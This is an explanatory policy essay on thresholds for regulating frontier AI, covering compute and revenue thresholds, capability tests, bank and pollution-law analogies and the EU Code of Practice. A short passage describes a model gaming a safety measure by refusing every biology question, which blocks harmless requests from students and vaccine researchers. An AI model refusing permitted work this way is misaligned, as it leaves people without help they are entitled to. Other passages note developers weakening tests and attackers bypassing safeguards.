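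Some proponents argue that a distilled model's compute total should include the compute used to train its teacher, the large model it learns from. Otherwise, they argue, a developer can get most of the large model's ability into a model with a low compute total. They credited a draft of the Commission's guidelines with counting teacher compute, but the final version exempts it. Similarly, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models, but the March 2026 amendments removed them.

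Counting a teacher model's compute toward its student's total would put every student of a very large model over the threshold, including weak ones that run on a phone. That may be tolerable if crossing the threshold leads only to a round of testing, but it probably isn't if it leads to a yearly audit.

The Commission's compute count exempts evaluations and attempts to make the model misbehave, provided they don't improve its capabilities. Casper and colleagues would also exempt training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that no developer cuts safety work to stay below the threshold. Developers could label ordinary improvements as safety work, so they would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report that an auditor can check.

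### Why a fixed threshold drifts

Even if compute is counted perfectly, a fixed threshold covers a different group of models over time. Suppose a legislature sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP when the largest training run uses exactly that much.

Developers' budgets then grow. Heim and Koessler report that the compute used in the largest runs has increased about fourfold a year since 2010. If that continues, the largest run three years later will use 6.4 × 10^27 FLOP, or 64 times the threshold. Chips also get cheaper. If the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, the rate they cite, the $70 million run will cost about $26 million three years later. The argument for raising the threshold is that companies far from the frontier will then cross it, and the regulator will have to supervise them all.

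The argument for lowering the threshold is that researchers keep finding better training methods, so the same capability takes less compute. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP at the start takes 3.3 × 10^25 after one year, 1.1 × 10^25 after two and about 3.7 × 10^24 after three. By then, a model as capable as the one the legislature worried about is below both 10^26 and the EU's threshold of 10^25. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the gain at 3 to 60 times a year, so threefold is a cautious assumption.

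Over three years, a threshold that stays at the frontier must rise to 6.4 × 10^27 operations, while one that tracks a fixed level of capability must fall to 3.7 × 10^24, more than 1,700 times lower. No single number can do both, so lawmakers have to decide which of the two they want the threshold to track.

Erben and colleagues would use compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models rather than all models above a fixed level of capability, because improving algorithms make a fixed level ever harder to track. According to Ansari, they recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. Belfield also says the threshold is meant to rise, so that it affects only a few systems.

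Raising the compute threshold regularly makes sense if the main danger comes from new abilities, which will probably appear first in the largest models. It makes much less sense if last year's models could already help someone build a weapon, because models with that ability become cheaper to train every year and a rising threshold leaves more of them uncovered.

Heim and Koessler leave open whether the threshold should rise or fall over time. If regulators set it low out of caution, they may raise it after learning that many of the covered models are harmless. Society may also get better at resisting attacks, so that a given capability does less damage. Heim and Koessler therefore treat the pace of algorithmic progress as the fastest rate at which a regulator might need to lower the threshold.

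They also criticise the AI Act for listing "increased hardware efficiency" among the reasons to change its thresholds. If the phrase refers to cheaper chips, it describes a change that lets more companies afford to train a 10^25 FLOP model without making that model any more dangerous. A regulator that raises the threshold for this reason reduces its workload but accepts more risk.

A law could try to avoid the second drift by measuring "effective compute", which adjusts raw compute for better algorithms. If today's methods are 27 times as efficient as those of three years ago, a training run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would count as 10^26. Heim and Koessler advise against using this measure in regulation for now. It would lose most of what makes raw compute attractive as a filter, because researchers disagree on which performance test to use for the adjustment, the result is uncertain until the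 model exists, and checking it may require access to the developer's trade secrets.

### Three ways to revise the threshold

An official can review the threshold and choose a new number, the law can schedule changes in advance, or the law can set a relative threshold that moves with the largest known training run. We can compare these options using six hypothetical models, all released three years after a legislature set a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Assume again that algorithms improve threefold a year, so that models A to E all match or exceed the capability that 10^26 FLOP produced when the threshold was set.

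| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Threshold still 10^26 | Official lowers it to 10^25 | Schedule divides it by three each year (now 3.7 × 10^24) | One tenth of the largest run (now 10^27) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10^28 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| B | 2 × 10^27 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| C | 4 × 10^26 | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| D | 5 × 10^25 | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
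| E | 5 × 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| F | 10^24 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

**Review by an official.** The official in the table has seen test results showing that models like D are dangerous. She would like to cover E too, but hundreds of university groups now train models of that size and her office could not supervise them. She therefore lowers the threshold only to 10^25. This corrects part of the drift from better algorithms but worsens the drift from bigger budgets, because it covers still more models. Raising the threshold to 10^27 would have had the opposite effects.

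Of the three methods, only a review can respond to evidence about harm, but both drifts continue until the official acts. Heim and Koessler therefore want someone to examine the threshold at least every couple of months, and Casper and colleagues suggest updates every three or six months. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) also recommends giving regulators the power to revise thresholds quickly. The American states' yearly reports to their legislatures fall well short of these proposals.

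A schedule that divides the threshold by three each year fully corrects for the assumed progress in algorithms, and developers can look up the threshold for any future year. But the number covered grows even faster, because the threshold falls while budgets rise. A schedule that multiplied the threshold by four each year would keep up with budgets, but it would cover only A, not B to E.

Both schedules also depend on a forecast of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become ten times more efficient each year, the original capability takes only 10^23 FLOP by the third year, and F has that capability but is not covered. If efficiency only doubles each year, the capability takes 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP by then, and E is covered although it is weaker than any model the legislature meant to regulate.

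**A relative threshold** set at one tenth of the largest run is 10^27, which covers A and B. It corrects for growing budgets without anyone having to forecast them. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, expect such a threshold to cover a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while the yearly number above any fixed threshold keeps growing. But a relative threshold worsens the drift from better algorithms. It has risen tenfold while the compute needed for the original capability has fallen by a factor of 27, and C, D and E are all free of duties.

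A relative threshold also makes each company's coverage depend on what its competitors train. If A's developer trains a new model with 3 × 10^28 FLOP, the threshold rises to 3 × 10^27 and B is no longer covered, though it is as dangerous as before. A company planning a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP can't be sure whether it will be covered. The regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a number every quarter and applying it only to runs that start afterwards. It would still need to know the size of the largest run, which the developer may prefer to keep secret. Heim and Koessler think that regulators should keep the power to adjust even a threshold that updates automatically.

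A law can also combine these methods in two tiers. Heim and Koessler argue that higher thresholds should carry stricter duties. In the example, a scheduled threshold of 3.7 × 10^24 could require A to E to notify the regulator and run basic tests, while a relative threshold of 10^27 could require A and B to undergo audits. The lower tier would keep growing, but its duties would be light.

However, the lower threshold can't fall indefinitely. As the compute needed to train a dangerous model shrinks, developers can train one on small groups of chips that nobody monitors. *The Closing Window* gives the extreme case, in which a single consumer graphics chip is enough. Governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible at that point.

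## The case for thresholds based on company size or model capability

Training compute measures what a developer puts into a model. Some critics of compute thresholds would instead cover any company that spends enough on advanced AI or earns enough from it. Others would test the finished model and cover it if the tests show that it can do something dangerous.

### Covering the company

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that much of the danger in frontier AI comes from how a company operates as a whole. A developer might guard a valuable training method so carelessly that a foreign state steals it and builds its own powerful models. It might hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such sabotage. A law that regulates models one at a time doesn't address these risks.

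Such a law can also miss dangers from internal use. Suppose a developer has one model that is a very skilled autonomous agent but lacks dangerous knowledge of biology, and a much weaker model that has that knowledge. An assessor who looked at each model separately might pass both, although serious risks could arise if the developer's staff used them together.

Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers. A manufacturer can't normally make a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so regulators can approve the pill. A bank's products can quickly become risky if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A chatbot that runs on its developer's computers is more like the bank's product, because attackers keep finding new ways to manipulate it and the developer keeps changing it. The comparison is weaker for a model whose weights anyone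 can download, since the developer no longer controls it.

Constant changes also make it hard to define a "new" model. A law that requires a safety report for every new model has to specify whether a small round of extra training, or a new set of tools attached to an old model, counts as one. A law that covers the company could instead require regular reports on everything the company is training, storing or running, and an extra report when it makes a decision that could add serious risk.

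Ball and Ramakrishnan offer an illustrative threshold that would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on research and development of broadly capable AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They expect such a threshold to need changing much less often than one based on models, because the leading companies and their budgets change more slowly than the technology. A legislator with no technical background can also understand a budget more easily than a training method.

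A spending threshold also avoids some awkward questions about counting compute. If a model keeps learning after its release, does all the compute used to run it count as training? If one model discovers a design that lets the next one train with less compute, should the law treat that next model as if it had used more? Regulators could answer these questions, but states might answer them differently and so disagree about whether the same model is covered.

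A company could try to evade the threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have dealt with this before. Banking law, for instance, has tests for whether companies are under common control. There are also only a handful of frontier developers, so this would be easy to spot.

The harder objection is that a small company can build a dangerous model. Bommasani and colleagues warn against the usual measures of company size for this reason, citing DeepSeek, a small Chinese developer of influential models. They add that these measures can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only trying out AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on general-purpose AI research, which largely solves the second problem but not the first. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for dangerous models far behind the frontier. Strict limits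 on who may possess or use such models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, so they put more hope in protecting infrastructure against attack. They still think the leading companies would need their own rules, because new kinds of risk are likely to appear at those companies first.

### Anthropic's combined test

A law can require a company to meet a compute threshold and a size threshold together. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, proposed such a test in June 2026 in its Advanced AI Framework, and it later turned the framework into a draft federal bill, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Under the test in Anthropic (2026), the law covers a developer if:

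training compute > 10^25 FLOP, and (annual AI revenue > $500 million or annual AI research spending > $1 billion)

A university group that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on a $30 million grant does not meet the size part of the test. A carmaker that spends $2 billion a year on AI but never trains a model above 10^25 FLOP does not meet the compute part. A start-up with almost no revenue meets both parts if it spends $1.5 billion on research and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. California's SB 53 would place that start-up only in its lower tier, because the higher tier depends on revenue.

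Once the law covers a developer, some of the developer's duties extend beyond its largest models. At least every six months, it must publish a report on the risks from all the models it offers to outsiders and from any internal model that is substantially riskier. The report can therefore include small models that could not have brought the company under the law.

Anthropic proposes that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year and that the $500 million figure rise with inflation. Its framework acknowledges that dangerous models may come to need less compute and suggests that lawmakers might then add a capability threshold.

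Anthropic's proposals offer some evidence on whether company thresholds are steadier than compute thresholds. In July 2025, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a threshold of around $100 million in revenue, or around $1 billion in research or capital spending. Eleven months later, the revenue figure had risen to $500 million, while the research figure was still $1 billion. Part of the increase may reflect SB 53, which had adopted the same revenue figure in the meantime. But revenue can grow quickly in a young industry, so a revenue threshold may need revising nearly as often as a compute threshold. Research spending looks like the better choice on this evidence, though a year is a short test.

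### How bank regulators update size thresholds

Bank regulators have much longer experience with company thresholds, and they have revised them in two quite different ways.

The Financial Stability Board, an international body of central banks, finance ministries and supervisors, publishes a list every November of banks whose failure could seriously disrupt the world economy. Size is one of five categories in which regulators score each bank, according to Yicai (第一财经) in *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (2026). The other four are the bank's links to other institutions, how hard it would be to replace, its complexity and its business across borders. Regulators measure the five categories with 13 indicators and combine the results into a weighted score.

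The score puts the bank in one of five "buckets", each with its own capital surcharge. Capital is money from shareholders and retained profits that can absorb losses. The surcharges are 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.5% of the bank's assets, adjusted for risk. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-adjusted assets that moves from the second bucket to the third needs another $5 billion of capital.

Banks can move between buckets each year without anyone amending a law. *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises* (Gandel, 2026) reports that on the November 2026 list of 29 banks, the French bank BNP Paribas moved up to the 2% bucket and Japan's MUFG moved down to the 1% bucket. BNP Paribas has until 1 January 2028 to comply. According to the Financial Stability Board's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025), an increase takes effect about fourteen months after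 the list, while a decrease applies at once unless the national authority delays it.

The method also adjusts for growth in the industry. Regulators divide each bank's figures by totals they update every year, so a bank that grows at the same pace as the others keeps roughly the same score. The scheme therefore works much like a relative threshold.

No bank is in the top bucket, and regulators want it to stay empty. Portfolio's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) describes the bucket's 3.5% surcharge as a deterrent to further growth. An AI law could also specify the duties of a tier that no developer has reached yet, so that companies know them in advance.

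The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required the US Federal Reserve to apply stricter standards to banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The statute itself set that number, and Congress raised it to $250 billion in a law that the president signed on 24 May 2018, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2018). The House passed the change by 258 votes to 159 and the Senate by 67 to 31.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (S. 2155)* (2018), the new law automatically applies the stricter standards only to banks with more than $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve runs stress tests on banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion to see whether they could survive a severe recession, and it may impose other standards on them case by case. Banks with between $50 billion and $100 billion are exempt from nearly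 all of the stricter standards but must still have a risk committee.

Supporters called the change necessary relief for overburdened banks. Opponents said it needlessly removed protections to benefit large and profitable banks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act (P.L. 115-174)*. The vote did not change the size of a bank with $80 billion in assets, so the revision depended on how much risk a majority in Congress would accept.

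Only legislatures can change the thresholds in the American state AI laws, as with the Dodd-Frank asset threshold. A yearly score for AI developers would be more flexible, but regulators would first have to agree on what to measure. Banks already report their assets and loans in standard ways, but there is no standard measure of how hard an AI developer would be to replace or how much damage its failure could do.

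### How developers define dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold targets the danger more directly. Bommasani and colleagues compare it to a US limit on lead in children's products, which is 100 parts per million in any part a child can reach. A laboratory can measure the lead itself, and the limit is the same whatever the manufacturer's size or the toy's production cost.

AI companies have written capability thresholds into their own safety policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the research organisation METR, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds such thresholds in nine. The most common concern help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

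OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it can use connected laboratory equipment to make a biological threat from start to finish without human help.

When a model reaches High, OpenAI must have suitable security while developing it and safeguards before releasing it. When a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model. The second rule addresses the internal risks that worry Ball and Ramakrishnan, but one model at a time.

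OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. The date matters because novices today can already use other AI models. If OpenAI compared each new model with the previous year's tools, each might seem to add little, and none would reach the High threshold even if the total help since 2021 was very large.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company replaced in February 2026, had similar levels. A model reached CBRN-3 if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It reached CBRN-4 if it could substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. At each level, Anthropic had to strengthen its security against theft and its safeguards against misuse.

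These definitions contain words like "meaningful" and "significantly", so they are closer to principles than rules. The policies of xAI and the start-up Magic rely more on scores in particular tests, which are easier to check but may not reflect how dangerous a model is as well.

The EU's Code of Practice includes a simple way to keep such thresholds current. A company that signs it must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one that its model has not reached. When a model reaches the highest tier, the company therefore has to define a higher one.

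### Testing problems

Test results on a finished model come too late for duties that should apply from the start of training. Ball and Ramakrishnan say that testing earlier may not help much, because dangerous abilities are hardest to detect during training and a half-trained model may not have a definite level of ability.

Test scores also lose their meaning as models improve. Suppose a law covers any model that scores above 80% on a test of finding security flaws in software. In the first year the best model scores 45%, which is good evidence that none of the models is a serious threat. Two years later, six models score between 94% and 97%. Some of them may be able to break into a power company and others may only find textbook errors, but their scores are too close to show which are which. The regulator then needs a harder test and has to decide what score on it indicates danger.

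Developers can replace easy tests with trials on people, which take more time and money. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic measured how much the model helped novices, how well it automated some of the work of acquiring a pathogen, and how accurately it answered a public set of biology questions. Outsiders can cheaply repeat only the last of these tests.

Since the developer usually does the testing, it can also affect the result. If its staff write poor instructions for the model, or give it too few tools or attempts, the model looks weaker than it is. Only seven of the twelve policies in METR's comparison include an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during tests. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI rule in New York that let companies decide whether it covered them, so many never complied.

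Ball and Ramakrishnan mainly worry that a capability threshold would reward ignorance. If a developer comes under the law when a test shows that its model is dangerous, it can stay exempt by never running the test. This is a bad incentive because governments and the public depend on developers to look for dangers in their models.

Companies have less incentive to skip capability tests if capability determines what they have to do but something else, such as research spending, determines whether the law covers them. For example, a law could require every company that spends more than $1 billion on research to test its models for dangerous capabilities. Skipping the tests would then break the law. A company might still test half-heartedly, which is why Anthropic's framework also calls for outside evaluators with access to the company's most capable models.

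Outsiders may find it easier to verify a model's capability than its compute. Bommasani and colleagues note that someone with access to a model may be able to reproduce its test results, whereas checking its training compute may require monitoring the developer's computers.

### Using several measures together

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that no single measure is enough. They distinguish thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's abilities, and its impact once in use. They argue that lawmakers should start with the law's purpose. A law meant to spare start-ups could exempt companies with few employees or little revenue, a law against misuse could use test results, and a law about disruption to society could count users. Practical considerations come second, such as how early a company can measure the quantity and whether outsiders can check it.

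Advocates of a flexible approach cite the criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act as an example. But the Act doesn't assign weights to the criteria, so a developer can't work out in advance whether its model will be classified as posing systemic risk.

Lawmakers can combine measures in more predictable ways. If a company must exceed *both* a compute and a revenue threshold, the law covers fewer companies and gives the regulator less work, but it misses dangerous models from small companies. If exceeding *either* is enough, the law covers more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. A weighted score, as in banking, lets a high value on one measure offset a low value on another, and a company that knows the formula can estimate its own score. The regulator must also keep each added measure up to date.

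### One developer under each threshold

Imagine a developer with $300 million in annual AI revenue that spends $1.4 billion a year on AI research. It has three models:

- **A chatbot**, trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and open to the public. Tests find no dangerous capabilities.
- **A biology model**, trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and sold to drug companies. Tests show that it gives novices meaningful help in making a known biological weapon.
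- **A coding model**, trained with 4 × 10^25 FLOP and used only by the developer's own staff. Nobody has tested whether it can carry out cyberattacks.

The capability threshold in the table covers models that give novices meaningful help with a known biological weapon or can automate serious cyberattacks.

| Threshold | Chatbot | Biology model | Coding model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute above 10^26 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
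| Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Company's AI revenue above $500 million | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Company's AI research spending above $1 billion | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Anthropic's combined test | Company covered; model in its risk report | Company covered; model in its risk report | Company covered; model in its risk report if substantially riskier than the others |
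| Capability | Not covered | Covered | Unknown until tested |
| Regulator weighs several criteria | Very likely covered | Possibly covered, once the regulator sees the tests | Hard to predict |

This developer spends far more than it earns, so it meets the spending threshold but not the revenue threshold. The spending threshold covers all three models, but the biology model gets the attention it needs only if the law also requires the company to test for dangerous capabilities and act on the results.

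Suppose the developer had never trained the chatbot or the coding model, but still spent $1.4 billion a year. The spending threshold would still cover it, but Anthropic's test would not, because the biology model is below 10^25 FLOP. If a start-up with a $20 million budget had trained the biology model instead, only the capability threshold or a regulator's own decision could bring it under the law, and either would require someone to test the model first.

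## The case for standards tied to the best available practice

A threshold determines which developers a law covers, but the law must also specify how good their precautions have to be. If a legislature requires filters that block 95% of requests for help with weapons, that requirement might look lax within a year. A best-available-practice standard is instead based on what the best developers achieve, so it rises as they improve.

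A standard tied to the best available practice suits a regulator that knows less than the companies it supervises. The regulator doesn't have to invent a safety method or guess what is possible, because someone is already using the method. Companies that lag behind can argue that catching up is expensive, but can hardly call it impossible. The weakness of this approach is that the standard will be lax if the whole industry is careless.

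### Four steps to a European factory permit

The European Union's *Directive 2010/75/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2010), usually called the Industrial Emissions Directive, requires large factories, power stations and some livestock farms to use the "best available techniques". "Best" means most effective at protecting the environment as a whole. "Available" means companies in the industry could adopt the technique at a viable cost, even if nobody in the EU uses it yet. "Techniques" covers both a plant's equipment and how people run and maintain the plant.

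The Commission first brings together member states, companies, environmental groups and the European Chemicals Agency to exchange information on what plants emit, which techniques they use and what those techniques cost. A special bureau runs the exchange, which may take up to four years for each industry. The EU set up the bureau in 1997, according to WECOOP's *Industrial Emissions Directive (IED)*.

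The second step is to write a reference document that describes the techniques in use, their emissions and any promising techniques still in development. A forum of governments, companies and environmental groups publishes an opinion on the draft.

Third, the Commission turns the most important parts into binding "conclusions", after a committee of member states has considered them. The conclusions give a range of emissions that plants achieve in normal operation with each technique or combination of techniques. For example, the range for dust from glass factories might be 5 to 20 milligrams per cubic metre of exhaust gas.

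The last step is to update the permit. A factory that now emits 30 milligrams must come down to 20 at most. Under the directive as amended in 2024, the company must also study whether it can reach 5, and the authority must set the strictest limit the factory can achieve. If the study shows that a new filter would bring this factory to 8, the limit should be about 8. The authority can't prescribe the filter, so the company may reach the limit another way. Authorities have four years from publication of the conclusions to update the permits and make sure factories comply.

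An authority can allow emissions above the range only if the cost of meeting it would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit because of the factory's location, local environmental conditions or technical characteristics. Our glass factory might be on a cramped site where a new filter would mean moving the furnace. A company doesn't qualify just because it is short of money. The authority must record its reasons in the permit and reconsider the exception at least every four years.

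The Commission aims to review each reference document every eight years. The binding range therefore changes in steps, although an authority can impose stricter requirements than the current range at any time.

### Two American methods

The US Clean Air Act has two versions of the idea, and they treat cost differently.

The first is "best available control technology", required by the permit programme for large new plants and major changes to existing ones. The permitting authority, usually a state agency, decides case by case what the plant can achieve, taking account of energy use, other environmental effects and cost. Under the usual "top-down" method, it lists the available controls, strikes out those that won't work at the plant and ranks the rest by effectiveness. The company must use the most effective one left unless there is a good reason to move down the list.

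Suppose the best filter removes 99% of a pollutant for $30 million a year, and the next best removes 97% for $4 million. The authority may decide that the extra two percentage points aren't worth $26 million. Three years later the better filter costs $6 million, and the authority requires it for the next plant. The standard has become stricter without anyone amending a rule, but the first plant keeps its old filter unless the company changes the plant or another rule applies.

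The second version covers hazardous pollutants such as mercury and benzene. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets national standards for each category of plant, and the statute specifies a minimum, called the floor. For existing plants, the floor is the average performance of the best 12% of plants for which the agency has data. If the category has fewer than 30 plants, the floor is the average of the best five. A new plant must do at least as well as the best similar plant already operating.

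In a category of 200 plants, the agency averages the best 12%, which is 24 plants. In a category of 20, it averages the best five, because 12% would be only two or three plants and one unusual plant could distort the average.

The agency may not weaken the floor because it is expensive. It considers cost only when deciding whether to require something stricter than the floor. Existing plants have up to three years to comply. The agency must review the standards at least every eight years in light of new practices and technology, though federal courts have held that it need not recalculate the floor each time.

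A floor can require a combination of emission levels that no single plant has achieved, because the agency may calculate the floor separately for each pollutant. The plants with the lowest mercury emissions may not be those with the lowest acid gas emissions. Industry lawyers have complained that the result is a "Franken-plant" that combines the best performance of several real ones.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

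The Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, bases its targets on the most efficient appliances on sale. When setting a target, the government also allows for expected technical progress and excludes models that depend on unusual technology other manufacturers could not reasonably adopt.

A manufacturer has to meet the target on average across the products it sells. If the target for refrigerators is 280 kilowatt-hours a year, a company can sell 600,000 that use 300 and 400,000 that use 250, because their average is 280. Customers can still buy the less efficient refrigerator.

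Averaging works for electricity because a kilowatt-hour saved in one kitchen makes up for one wasted in another. It would work badly for dangerous AI models because, if a developer offers one well-protected model and one poorly protected one, a criminal will use the poorly protected one.

### A floor for seven AI developers

Suppose a law applies the American floor to AI, and seven developers take the same test. The regulator's staff send requests for help with biological weapons and count how many the safeguards block. The results are hypothetical.

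| Developer | Requests blocked now | Let through per 1,000 now | Let through per 1,000 at the floor or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 10 | 10 |
| B | 98% | 20 | 20 |
| C | 97% | 30 | 30 |
| D | 95% | 50 | 40 |
| E | 91% | 90 | 40 |
| F | 80% | 200 | 40 |
| G | 60% | 400 | 40 |

There are fewer than 30 developers, so the regulator averages the best five:

(99 + 98 + 97 + 95 + 91) / 5 = 96

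D, E, F and G must all improve to 96%. D and E fail a standard that their own results helped to set, which is normal when the standard is an average.

Most of the benefit comes from the weakest developers. If all seven receive the same number of dangerous requests, the floor cuts the number that get through by almost three-quarters, and G alone accounts for more than half of the reduction. The benefit may be even larger, since people who want help with a weapon will look for the model whose safeguards are easiest to bypass.

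The other methods would set different requirements. A Top Runner-style target would start from A's 99% and give the other six developers a few years to reach it. Under the European method, experts might settle on a range of 95% to 99%, and the authority would then ask how close to 99% each developer could get. The rule for new American plants would require every new model to match A immediately. Developers replace models so often that this rule would soon cover most models in use.

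Suppose that by the next revision D, E, F and G have each improved to exactly 96% and the others haven't changed. The best five now average 97.2%, so C fails as well, although nobody has invented anything since the first round. If the regulator repeats the calculation often enough, the floor approaches A's 99%. That may be desirable, but the law then effectively requires the best result, reached in stages. A regulator could avoid this by raising the floor only when there is a real technical advance, as American courts allow the EPA to do.

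### Why AI is harder than air pollution

There are few AI firms, so each one can have a large effect on the floor. A single plant matters little in an average of 24, but with five developers in the average, each has a fifth of the weight. If E lets its result slip from 91% to 80%, the floor falls from 96% to 93.8%, and D passes without doing anything. If A leaves the market, the floor falls to 92.2%. A developer could do badly on purpose to make its future duties lighter, or worry that doing well will make them heavier. If there are only five developers, the floor is the average of the whole industry, whether its practice is good or bad.

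Standards tied to the best available practice are harder to apply to AI because developers may keep their methods secret. A supplier of dust filters will sell the same filter to every factory, but an AI developer may build its safeguards in-house and treat them as a trade secret. Other developers would then know that its results are possible but not how to match them. Publishing the method could also show attackers how to get around it.

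The EU's factory rules offer a partial solution. Companies share confidential data with the Commission and with officials who have signed a non-disclosure agreement, while industry and environmental groups normally see it only in anonymous form. Anonymity protects a glass factory that is one of hundreds, but with seven well-known AI developers, people could probably guess whose data they were reading.

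**Developers can game the measure.** A model that refuses every question about biology blocks 100% of dangerous requests, but it also blocks harmless ones from students and vaccine researchers. The regulator also needs to test how often a model answers harmless requests, and to set a minimum for that. This brings back the "Franken-plant" problem, because the developers that are best at blocking dangerous requests may be the worst at answering harmless ones.

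The regulator also has to write the test. If it publishes the test requests, developers can train their models to refuse those and little else. If it keeps them secret, it must write new ones regularly, because some leak and attackers find new tricks. A developer that blocks 99% of simple requests may block only 70% of requests from someone who has spent a week looking for weaknesses.

Even an honest test gives an imprecise result. Suppose the regulator sends 200 requests to a developer that would block 96% of all such requests in the long run. Chance alone could easily produce a score anywhere from about 93% to 99%, a range wider than the gap between D and B. With 10,000 requests, the uncertainty shrinks to about 0.4 percentage points either way. A plant's emissions also vary from day to day, and the EPA allows for this when it calculates a floor.

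The approach can still be useful for AI. The gap between 60% and 96% is large enough that a floor could reliably identify G despite a good deal of noise and gaming, but a floor is much less reliable for deciding whether D has done enough. The method also works better for practices that an inspector can observe directly, such as whether a developer encrypts its model weights or gives outside evaluators enough time.

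### "State of the art" in the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is the nearest thing in current AI law to a standard tied to the best available practice. Its safety and security chapter is for companies whose models are in the AI Act's higher tier. Signatories promise to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework for managing systemic risks and to use state-of-the-art methods for several specific tasks, such as evaluating models.

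As an exception, a company may use a less advanced method if that method conclusively rules out a risk. For example, if a model fails even basic questions about laboratory work, the company need not run an elaborate trial with human volunteers to show that the model can't help someone make a pathogen. A company may also use its own method. If that method is at least as safe and more efficient, the Code treats it as an advance in the state of the art that others might adopt.

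Signing the Code is voluntary. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed, while Meta has declined. A company that doesn't sign must still show the Commission that it meets the Act's duties in some other way, such as by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It can also expect more questions and requests for access to its models. The Code therefore also influences what companies that haven't signed it do.

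The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, rather than as what the best companies do. The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which summarises a memo written with researchers at Oxford, argues that this goes beyond best practice. A practice becomes "best practice" because companies accept it, but the state of the art should depend on evidence that independent experts can check, whoever produced it.

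Suppose a university team publishes a filter that blocks 99.8% of the regulator's dangerous test requests, and two other laboratories repeat the result. A floor set by the American rule for existing plants wouldn't change, because none of the seven developers uses the filter. On The Future Society's reading, the filter could become the state of the art if developers can adopt it, its benefits justify its burden, and outsiders can verify that it works.

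This prevents a careless industry from setting itself a careless standard, but it also makes the duty harder to predict. A developer can read its competitors' published policies, but it can't easily tell which measures from recent research papers have become legal requirements. According to The Future Society, neither the Act nor the Code settles how to choose between competing claims. It wants the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, to assess new measures with help from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The office would also keep a register of measures that currently count as state of the art, with access to sensitive details restricted. The register would serve some of the same purposes as the reference documents for factories.

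### How the Code stays current

Each company that signs the Code must keep its own framework up to date. It must reassess the framework within 12 months of putting a model on the market and every year after that, considering how it expects to develop and use its models over the following 12 months. It must reassess sooner if there are reasonable grounds to think that the framework no longer works.

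Suppose a company releases a model on 1 March. Its first reassessment is due within a year, but if someone publishes a technique in September that defeats most of the model's safeguards, the company must reassess then. A serious incident at another company can also trigger a reassessment, if it involved a similar model and suggests that the first company's own risks are unacceptable. When the company updates the framework, it must record what it changed and why, and give the AI Office the full version within five business days.

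For each risk with defined tiers, companies must also estimate when they will have a model in a higher tier than any they have now, and describe in advance the safeguards that model would need. These estimates may well be wrong, but they give the regulator some warning.

These annual reviews change how a company applies the Code but not its text. Under the AI Act, the AI Office is to encourage reviews of codes of practice "as appropriate", without a timetable. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the independent experts who chaired the drafting called for regular reviews, for example every two years, with emergency updates in very rare cases and continuing guidance from the AI Office in between. They intended the regular schedule to make the Code more predictable for companies.

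The chairs wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years and asked the Commission to raise the threshold or otherwise limit the duties to the most advanced models. A duty to match the forefront of research is reasonable for a company near that forefront, but it could be far too heavy for the 200th company to cross a compute threshold that nobody has updated.

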